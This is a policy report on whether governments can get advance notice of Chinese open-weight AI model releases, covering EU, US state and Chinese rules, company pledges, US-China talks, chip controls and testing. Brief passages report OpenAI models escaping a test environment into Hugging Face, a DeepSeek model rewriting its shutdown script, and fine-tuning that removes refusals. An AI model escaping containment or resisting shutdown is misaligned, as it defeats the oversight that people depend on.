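There is little evidence that customers pay more for a tested model, and Anthropic's experience suggests that cooperation does not guarantee government sales. Anthropic had had a testing agreement since 2024, but in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. RUSI warned that closeness to Washington could put off customers abroad, who may prefer an open model that no foreign government can switch off.

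### What evidence would settle it?

To show that notice itself changes market share, a researcher would need to compare reviewed models with similar unreviewed ones over the same weeks and at similar prices. If, for example, reviewed models lost three percentage points of the market around their launch and unreviewed models lost two, notice could explain about one point. The other two would come from something that affected both groups, such as a cheap new competitor.

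The June data cannot support this comparison because Fable 5's withdrawal coincided with GLM-5.2's launch and a large difference in price. GPT-5.6 would be a better case, since OpenAI limited its release without withdrawing a model customers already used. A company that sells both open and closed models would be an even better case, because it might submit only the closed ones while the exemption lasts.

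Researchers would also need to follow individual customers. If giving notice does lasting damage, some customers would leave while waiting for a reviewed model and stay away after its release, even when its price is competitive. If customers leave mainly because of price, they would respond to discounts regardless of when the review took place. OpenRouter and Ramp have records that could help distinguish these patterns, but outsiders don't know when each company submitted a model or whether the review delayed its launch. The government could publish the dates of each review after the model's release without revealing anything about the tests.

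## Can developers abroad be brought into a notice arrangement?

The EU's AI Act appears to be the only Western law in force that can require a Chinese developer to tell a government about a powerful model before releasing it. There is no public record of a Chinese developer giving such notice. Other laws and agreements either call for something different or direct the information to Beijing.

| Route | Whom it binds | What they disclose | When | Hold over a firm that only publishes weights |
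|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a large enough model in the EU | Notification to the European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will qualify | Fines and withdrawal orders, hard to enforce abroad |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, mostly those with high revenue | Public safety reports, and incidents to the state | At or before release; 15 days after discovering an incident | Fines of up to $1 million |
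| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers active in the state | Safety plans and incidents | From January 2027; 72 hours for incidents | Fines |
| Chinese service filing | Companies offering AI services to the public in China | Security assessment, to Chinese regulators | Before the service opens | Little, if the firm offers no service in China |
| Chinese export registration | Exporters of listed technologies | Registration with Chinese officials | Before export | Strong |
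| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed, including Z.ai | Safety plans, with more detail for home governments | No fixed period before release | None |
| US-China channel | The two governments | AI incidents | When something goes wrong | None |

### The European duty to notify

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also covers models that are given away, because its preamble lists direct download as one way of placing a model on the market. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

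The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing before a long training run, so the deadline can fall well before release. If a developer decides on such a run at the start of March and publishes the weights in July, it should notify the Commission by mid-March.

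Notice to the Commission would come earlier than the 30 days in the American framework, but the Commission would learn less. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold, without having to give a release date or hand over a copy.

The threshold also misses some important models. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the threshold. Turning V3 into R1 added only about 5%. DeepSeek would therefore have had no automatic duty to notify anyone about R1, even if the rules had applied in January 2025. They took effect that August.

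Newer models are larger. One that uses 50 billion parameters per token would cross the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens, so some recent Chinese models may well have crossed it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users. But it has to know about the model first, and it would learn of an unannounced release only after the weights are published.

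The notification rules also have a gap for upgrades. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treated everything a developer builds on the same large training run as one model. If Moonshot had notified the Commission of Kimi K3, it might not have had to send a new notification for K3.1 Pro, which was much better at hacking. It would only have had to keep its safety documentation up to date.

### Could Brussels enforce it?

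The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, impose fines and have a model taken off the market, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). The higher figure applies, so the maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

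These powers work best against a company with offices and customers in Europe. A Chinese firm that only publishes weights may have no European assets to seize. A withdrawal order could take down a download page but would not remove copies people had already downloaded. The Commission has more influence over developers that also sell subscriptions or online access to Europeans, as several Chinese companies do, because they could lose those sales.

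A developer could also try to withdraw from the European market through its licence terms. Tencent's licence for some of its Hunyuan models excludes users in the EU, Britain and South Korea. Such an exclusion may shift the legal duties to a European company that builds a product with the model anyway, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model.

The AI Office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office still moved quickly, sending model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There is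 no similar public report about a Chinese developer.

Even the most cooperative companies don't always keep the EU informed. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

A Chinese developer that notified the Commission would no longer be an outside developer. But American and British testers might still know nothing, because the AI Act restricts what the Commission can do with companies' confidential information.

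### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to disclose information to the public. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it makes the model available to others. It could satisfy this rule by publishing the report and the weights together, which would give officials no warning.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send California summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. California may learn of a danger this way before a model is released, but developers do not have to announce their next model. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

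Few Chinese developers are likely to fall under the law at present. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold. DeepSeek V3 was trained with about 3% of the operations needed to reach the law's threshold. Most startups are also exempt from the heavier duties because of the revenue test, however capable their models are.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. New Yorkers will download Chinese weights, but courts would have to decide whether that gives the state power over a company in Beijing. California would face much the same problem, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation would matter little to a large company. A small company with no American assets could ignore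 the fine.

### What Chinese developers tell Beijing

China has had its own filing rules since August 2023. Before launching an AI service that is open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion, a company must assess the service's security and file details with the regulator. Under the accompanying standard, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversive political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

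These tests mainly examine what a chatbot tells its users. A model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into networks, so the results would be of limited use to UK AISI or CAISI even if Beijing shared them. The rules also exempt companies that don't offer a service to the public in China, so publishing weights abroad does not trigger a filing.

Chinese officials gained another way to learn of a release on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries began requiring companies to register before exporting some AI technologies. Those technologies are among 23 that the ministries proposed the same day to add to China's export control list. The additions were still in draft at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

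The rules are unusually generous to open models. A developer that wants to open-source a restricted AI technology would get an automatic licence and could export the technology almost as soon as it reported the export, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and so would selling foreigners access to a model through an app or online service, as long as the model itself stays in China.

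Even an automatic licence requires an application, so for any model the list covers, Beijing would get something close to the advance notice that Western governments lack. It is unclear whether Moonshot had to register Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 19 days after the rule took effect. If it did, registration evidently didn't delay the release for long.

The draft could stop developers from releasing models with strong hacking skills. It would restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI and prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI. An open-weight model like GLM-5.3 can do both to some extent. The automatic licence would not help if officials decided that such a model counted as malicious-code technology, but releases could continue much as before if they applied the ban only to specialised tools.

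### Will Beijing limit open weights?

The October draft followed months of private talks about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The commerce ministry led the talks from June, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) were among the companies involved. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the strongest future models inside the country, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Officials had not decided at that point, and the ministries later chose something near the lighter end.

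Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought Chinese leaders had not yet decided how to balance development and security for open models. They routinely demand both. Some people thought President Xi Jinping had settled the matter in his speech in Shanghai on 17 July, when he called for countries to encourage open source. Webster disagreed because Xi had also asked for AI to stay secure and controllable.

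Beijing has good reasons to want Chinese developers to keep releasing model weights. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and made it harder for American companies to charge high prices. They also suit startups that lack the chips to serve millions of users themselves. Open models have become part of China's diplomacy too. Lim and Wen (2026) reported in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that Xi used the Shanghai conference to launch a World AI Cooperation Organization and to offer AI as an "international public good".

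Webster doubted the common prediction that the Communist Party would eventually stop open releases to keep dissidents from using them. The best models need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and the state already watches the platforms a dissident would need to reach people. He thought a cyber threat to China's own interests was a more plausible reason to stop them. In July, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego also told Shen (2026) that China might come to find such models too dangerous to release, as the US had with Mythos.

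There is no sign that Beijing had reached that conclusion by early December. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, described the October proposal as a signal that China could shut off the supply but was not doing so. That reading fits the terms of the draft. It also means Western governments could lose access to the models, or find that only Beijing knows when they will be released, without having any say.

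### What the companies have promised

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the only Chinese company among the first 16 to do so. Signatories promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish their safety plans by the next summit, in February 2025.

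Z.ai does not appear to have published a plan by that deadline. Its delay of GLM-5.3's weights came closer to the spirit of the pledge, but it did not state a threshold for stopping the release.

Full compliance with the commitments would still not have given Western governments much notice. The commitments set no notice period, and a company that can't publish sensitive details should share them with trusted bodies such as its "home government", which is the US government for OpenAI but the Chinese government for Z.ai.

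In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar pledge from a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for risks and to be more open about safety, but they did not promise to warn foreign officials of a release.

DeepSeek went into more detail on 3 December 2026 with a policy on when it would publish weights. For each of four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control), it planned to compare a new model with the best existing ones:

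| Level | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a clear margin of safety |

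DeepSeek also promised to test each model without its server-side filters. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without such filters and 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

One weakness of the levels is that they depend on what other companies have already released. If Moonshot publishes a model that is excellent at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would then count as L1 for that risk, although it would have been L2 a month earlier. This makes sense for measuring how much harm one more release adds, but it also allows every developer to follow the least careful one.

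Published accounts of DeepSeek's AI risk management policy do not mention the company telling any government about a model. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams that include management, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questioned whether companies would keep such promises once safety conflicted with profit.

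DeepSeek's promise has also become less firm. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the company had removed the document from its website by 4 December. The site also reported that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models.

Western officials could still use the policy if DeepSeek follows it. Its four risks closely match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and "systemic risk" is a term from the AI Act, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind. A company that has tested its model and scheduled a committee vote has most of what it would need to send a short notification.

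### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Five people told Reuters in July that both governments were worried about the risks from each other's frontier models (AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026). The agenda was expected to include open-source risks and intellectual property theft (Li, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, 2026).

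On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed an alert system in which each country would tell the other about AI incidents that threatened national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that Beijing had not yet accepted and that chip controls were not part of the discussion.

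Within a week, China and the US agreed to hold regular talks, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel on AI (Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026)). There is no public sign that the November round produced any promise about new models.

An incident-alert channel between Washington and Beijing might help them avoid blaming each other if someone used an open-weight model to attack a power grid. But incident alerts come too late to serve as advance notice of a release, so no one would have learned through it that Kimi K3 was coming. Once the channel existed, officials could extend it to cover releases without negotiating a new institution.

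Arms control offers a precedent for such an addition. Under a 1988 agreement, the US and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. They disclosed the planned date, launch area and impact area, but nothing about how the missile worked. An AI version could cover the release date, whether the weights would be public, and the developer's own scores on a few hacking and biology tests. Once a model's weights were public, the other side could check its scores, which would be harder to do for a closed American model.

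Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with signatures from 20 other countries and the EU's backing, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A neutral body could in principle receive notice from a Chinese developer without passing the model to an American agency. However, the EU's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation, and a body without the US or China would have few frontier models to monitor.

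### Why each side might refuse

A Chinese developer that gave the US government early access would hand its model to officials who have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Good test results could also hurt the developer, since evidence that a Chinese model was close to the frontier would strengthen the case in Washington for tighter chip controls.

Chinese law might also be an obstacle. Under the October draft, publishing restricted weights worldwide would qualify for an automatic licence. But the ministry did not list privately sending the same weights to CAISI two weeks earlier among the cases for easy treatment, so a developer might need full permission. Letting CAISI use the model online would avoid that problem, because the draft does not restrict such access.

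American officials would find it harder to agree if Beijing asked for the same in return. Early access to a closed model would give Chinese developers a head start on distilling it, and early access to the weights would give them the model itself. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which makes it difficult for his officials to defend any deal to tell Beijing what American companies are about to release.

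Developers have less reason to fear early access when they release open-weight models. A developer that plans to publish its weights on 15 June gives up little secrecy by showing them to a tester on 1 June, though a rival that heard about the model could bring forward its own launch.

The same notice period would also affect the two countries differently. If Lambert is right that Z.ai releases models within days of finishing them, a 30-day rule might delay Z.ai by nearly a month and an American company hardly at all. Chinese negotiators could fairly see that as an attempt to slow down Chinese developers. A period of one or two weeks would be easier to accept, because Moonshot and Z.ai have recently left gaps of about that length anyway.

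*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said that talks gave Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Washington therefore has good reason to keep talking, but Beijing has as much reason to be careful about what it discloses. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who still saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Both countries are exposed because an attacker can use a Chinese open-weight model as easily against a hospital in China as against one in the United States.

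### Hosting sites and cloud companies

If developers won't notify governments, the companies that distribute their models might. Most people find open-weight models on Hugging Face, an American company. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of its downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers did. A government could ask the site to report any very large model that a developer uploads privately before launch. It could also require the site to hold such files for two weeks.

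Reporting would take little effort, but it would give no advance notice if a developer uploaded the files on launch day. A mandatory hold would be harder to avoid on Hugging Face, but developers could release their models elsewhere. Alibaba runs a rival site, ModelScope, and in 2023 Mistral released a model by posting a link that let users download it from one another over a file-sharing network.

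A hold on one site could even make matters worse. If the same weights were on ModelScope from the first day, a determined attacker would download them there, while law-abiding companies and researchers who rely on Hugging Face would wait two weeks to start testing their defences.

Developers stay on the big Western sites for the audience. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese ones, and that kind of adoption brings a startup customers and investors. A developer might therefore accept a short delay or fill in a form to stay on those sites, but it would be less likely to accept a month's delay or a rule that sent its unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

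Cloud companies that sell access to Chinese models have some bargaining power too. They could agree to offer a new model on launch day only if its developer had given government testers a copy beforehand. The security review in GLM-5.3's licence already gives Z.ai and the largest cloud companies a reason to negotiate. But a small hosting company that refused to join could take the business, and anyone with enough chips could run the model without a cloud company.

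Cloud companies can also alert governments to a model while a developer is still training it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. That part of the proposal rested on President Biden's now-rescinded AI order. A developer could avoid such a rule by renting from a cloud company in another country or by using chips in China, and officials would not learn the release date from the report.

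## What can governments do once the weights are public?

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Advance notice would have let officials test the model while its developer could still change it, and given defenders a few weeks to prepare. Governments may still be able to recover some of that preparation time after publication.

The model's built-in refusals do little to slow an attacker. Two House committee chairs reported in November 2026 that changes costing an estimated $4,400 cut refusal rates for Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

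The American government has adopted or considered these measures:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Preparation time it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | In force | None |
| Barring American companies from hosting Chinese models | Considered | None |
| Making companies disclose which Chinese models they use | Under discussion in November | None |
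| Limiting remote access to American chips | In force since 19 November | Possibly weeks or months, for later models |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened | Unknown |
| Testing every major release and publishing the results | Irregular | Days to weeks |

### The federal ban on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used a 2018 law on risky suppliers to order federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they have, including other companies' products built on its models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS published it only on 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. DHS did not explain when the 60 days began, but if they began on the order's date, the deadline passed four weeks before publication.

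The US order to remove DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies leaves private companies and individuals free to use them (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Agencies may also struggle to comply because it is hard to find every outside product that contains a DeepSeek model (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026).

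DHS was mainly worried that government data would reach Chinese servers. It also warned of security flaws in DeepSeek's app and possible malware in the models. These concerns are reasonable for an office, but they have little to do with how an attacker could use the weights. The order also covers only DeepSeek, and by October Moonshot and Z.ai had both released models better at hacking than DeepSeek V4.

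South Korea's experience shows the limits of this kind of rule. Its government restricted DeepSeek on official computers in February 2025. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial firms. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The restriction was meant to prevent data leaks and applied only to official computers, so it could not stop criminals from using the model.

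### The House chairs' report

That account of the Korean attacks comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report by House chairs Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They spent seven months looking at why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

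Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure. One handles about 80,000 customer conversations a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so no invoice or contract would have revealed the use. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

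The chairs compared this with the case of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Congress heard warnings about the companies' equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argued that AI models are even harder to trace because people can adapt and rename them.

The comparison is more accurate for tracing than for replacement. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Unlike equipment on a mast, a language model can be replaced without physical work. A company that uses Qwen to summarise support calls might only need to choose another model and test it.

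Among their 12 recommendations, the chairs want the federal government to keep Chinese models out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it, with few exceptions. They would also bar the models from the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components in a product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they also called for systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an American open-weight initiative.

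A bill of materials would help after a surprise release. If testers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote insecure code, a power company could use it to check within hours whether any of its suppliers used the model. The list would not show which criminals were using the model.

Governments could regain some advance notice if businesses moved to American open-weight models, because officials could ask those developers for early access, which they have little hope of getting from Moonshot. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on legislation to promote such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. But the White House framework exempted open models when officials described it in August, and a strong American open-weight model would be as available to attackers as a Chinese one.

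### What the Commerce Department could prohibit

The Commerce Department has broader power to restrict technology from foreign adversaries through its Information and Communications Technology and Services program. A former State Department official suggested in Just Security using the program to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese AI services, and cited two precedents.

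In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Russian law can compel companies to help the intelligence services, and antivirus software has deep access to a customer's computer. The department judged this risk unacceptable however well the products worked.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department defined a category of technology used in connected vehicles, which exchange data over the internet, and banned any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction from providing it.

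The Kaspersky precedent fits a Chinese online service better than it fits downloaded weights. Kaspersky could send updates to its customers' computers, but a company that runs Kimi on its own servers need not give Moonshot any access. The official replied that local copies still carry risks, such as hidden weaknesses and answers that repeat Chinese government positions on politics. Those risks are in the model itself, so officials would need tests to determine how serious they are.

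A category rule would be more useful against surprise releases because it could apply to a new model from an unknown company on the day it came out. But the category would be hard to define. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train versions of Meta's Llama, and Anysphere did further work on Moonshot's model before selling it as Composer 2. A rule that covered only the original Chinese models would be easy to avoid, but extending it to every descendant would make it difficult to enforce.

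The administration has repeatedly considered going further and then held back. In 2025 it looked at an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, Axios reported. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of companies that Americans need a licence to supply. The administration halted the plan to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

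Kimi K3 revived the debate a month later. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on Axios, reported that officials were then considering procurement limits and security warnings instead of a ban. But in late August the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite objections from Nvidia and other technology companies, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

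Putting a developer on the Entity List might achieve less than either side expects. The list mainly restricts what Americans supply to a company, and someone who downloads published weights supplies nothing. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, but the official noted in Just Security that two American programming tools, Cursor and Windsurf, had integrated its models. Axios, however, described listing a developer as effectively cutting off American access to its models.

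By November officials were discussing a milder idea, which was to make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites which Chinese models they used, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The former State Department official had already called such labels meaningless without public test results. That seems right for customers, who would learn only that the model was Chinese. The labels would be more useful to officials, who would get a partial list of which companies depend on which models.

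### Can chip controls delay the next release?

Chip controls can't affect a model that is already public, but they could give governments more time before the next one. A longer capability lag is at least as useful to a defender as the same amount of notice.

Chinese developers can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had used advanced chips both directly and through clusters in Thailand, according to Just Security. By August, officials were working on a response, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The Commerce Department issued it in mid-November.

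ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the new rule as a restriction on remote access to chips and servers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule does this by limiting sales of AI chips to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requiring licences for five more countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

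The best evidence that the rule could work is a forecast by Moonshot, a Chinese developer. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast is second-hand, and the rule may not cut off access completely.

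If the forecast is right, a simple model gives an idea of how much time it would add. Suppose Moonshot needs at least four months to match a new American capability but publishes a major model only every six months. On average, the capability then waits another three months for the next release:

$$\text{average lag} = \text{shortest possible lag} + \frac{\text{time between releases}}{2}$$

The average lag is therefore seven months. If Moonshot releases a major model only once a year, the lag averages ten months. The three-month increase is three times the longest notice period in the American framework.

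The gain is smaller when several developers are competing. Between 24 April and 23 October 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot launched five strong models, an average of about 46 days apart. If all three worked at half that speed, they would still launch a model every three months or so, and the average wait would grow by only about three weeks. The estimate assumes that any of the new models could match the American capability, which is generous to the Chinese developers. It also leaves out any increase in the shortest possible lag, which a chip shortage could well cause.

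It is unclear how well past controls worked. When Washington first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, some experts thought the US was at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). By 2026, with the controls in force, the lead had shrunk to months, but it might have shrunk faster without them.

Chinese chips also weaken export controls. Z.ai has trained some models on Huawei hardware. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes GLM-5 as compatible with Huawei chips, which may mean only that people can run it on them, not that Z.ai trained it on them. With domestic chips available, export controls probably couldn't stop new releases, but they still have some effect because Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's.

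Upgrades are a bigger problem, because turning V3 into R1 took only a small fraction of the computing used to train V3. A developer that already has a good base model and some chips could, even under strict controls, still produce a dangerous upgrade. Moonshot's forecast concerns major releases, so it might not apply to upgrades.

The November rule is too new to have shown any effect. In early December, Congress was also considering tighter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

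### Would sanctions for distillation help?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in summer 2026 to sanction Chinese companies that distil American models. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

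On 19 October, Washington used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 to impose related sanctions on five Chinese firms linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). The government blocked one venture capital fund's property and banned almost all transactions with it (Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a repost of the Treasury notice).

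Sanctions for trade secret theft would hurt a developer like Moonshot, which needs investors and foreign subscribers. But officials would first have to argue that copying a model's answers is trade secret theft, which is much less clear than when an employee takes files. The sanctions also would not stop the developer from publishing weights.

Sanctions could shorten the warning that governments get now. A company with no foreign customers has less commercial reason to hold back a new model's weights after launch, and it might publish them at once to keep its influence abroad. Nobody has tested this, but officials should weigh it before they sanction a developer that uses staged release.

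### Testing every major release

The former State Department official proposed a different order in Just Security: test Chinese models and publish the results, turn the results into standards, and only then restrict the models that fail. NIST could write the standards under its existing powers but could not make them compulsory. Cloud companies and large customers might adopt them first, and federal buyers could follow.

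NIST guidance has become binding before. SP 800-171 began as advice on protecting sensitive government information and is now a condition of defence contracts. The large cloud companies currently promise little about Chinese models. Of these companies, only Microsoft has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, before offering it to customers, and Microsoft's documentation now leaves safety evaluation of such models to the customer.

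Speed matters most for preparation. CNAS called for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release, less than half the time the fastest assessments have taken so far. CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 came out 34 days after launch. A report within 72 hours would have come out eight days before the weights and given defenders another 31 days to prepare, about as long as the longest notice period in the American framework.

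Testers could not do everything in three days. They would have been using Z.ai's own service with its filters on. Japan's institute underestimated GLM-5.3 nearly fourteenfold until it fixed its settings. A short first report on hacking, followed by a fuller one a few weeks later, would be more realistic. CAISI would need the tests, chips and staff ready before the launch, because it would have no time to find them afterwards.

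Allies could share the work of testing models. The US and nine other governments, including Britain's, already exchange testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The official proposed turning this exchange into standing joint assessments and inviting other governments, such as those of India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. One institute could then start testing a model's hacking abilities while another tested its biology capabilities. Shared results would also make it harder for Beijing to dismiss a restriction as American protectionism.

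CNAS also suggested monthly meetings with close allies and a secret testing programme at the Energy Department. The tests could help fill the gap on biological weapons. But hospitals and software companies would not see the results, so someone would have to turn them into warnings those organisations could use.

The $5 billion that Congress provided for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment would pay for about 80 years of testing by CAISI at the official's figure of $60 million a year. But a fixed deadline for publishing results might do more than funding to prevent another delay like the one with R1.

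Quick results are useful only if somebody acts on them. CNAS wanted CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to issue alerts about Chinese models and set up a centre where companies could share information on AI threats. If a new model can turn known flaws into working attacks, the useful warning is to install existing patches this week instead of next month. Faster patching also protects people against attackers in countries that American restrictions can't reach.

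### The case against restricting the models

Companies choose these models because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. In the most recent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A ban would therefore force many companies to accept a weaker model or pay for a closed one. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that run these models, but customers' choices support his view.

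Open weights also have security advantages. A company can keep its data on its own computers, and researchers can inspect the model for hidden weaknesses. Engineers at Vercel used GLM-5.3 to search for bugs. A general ban would take the model away from law-abiding defenders, while attackers would keep their copies.

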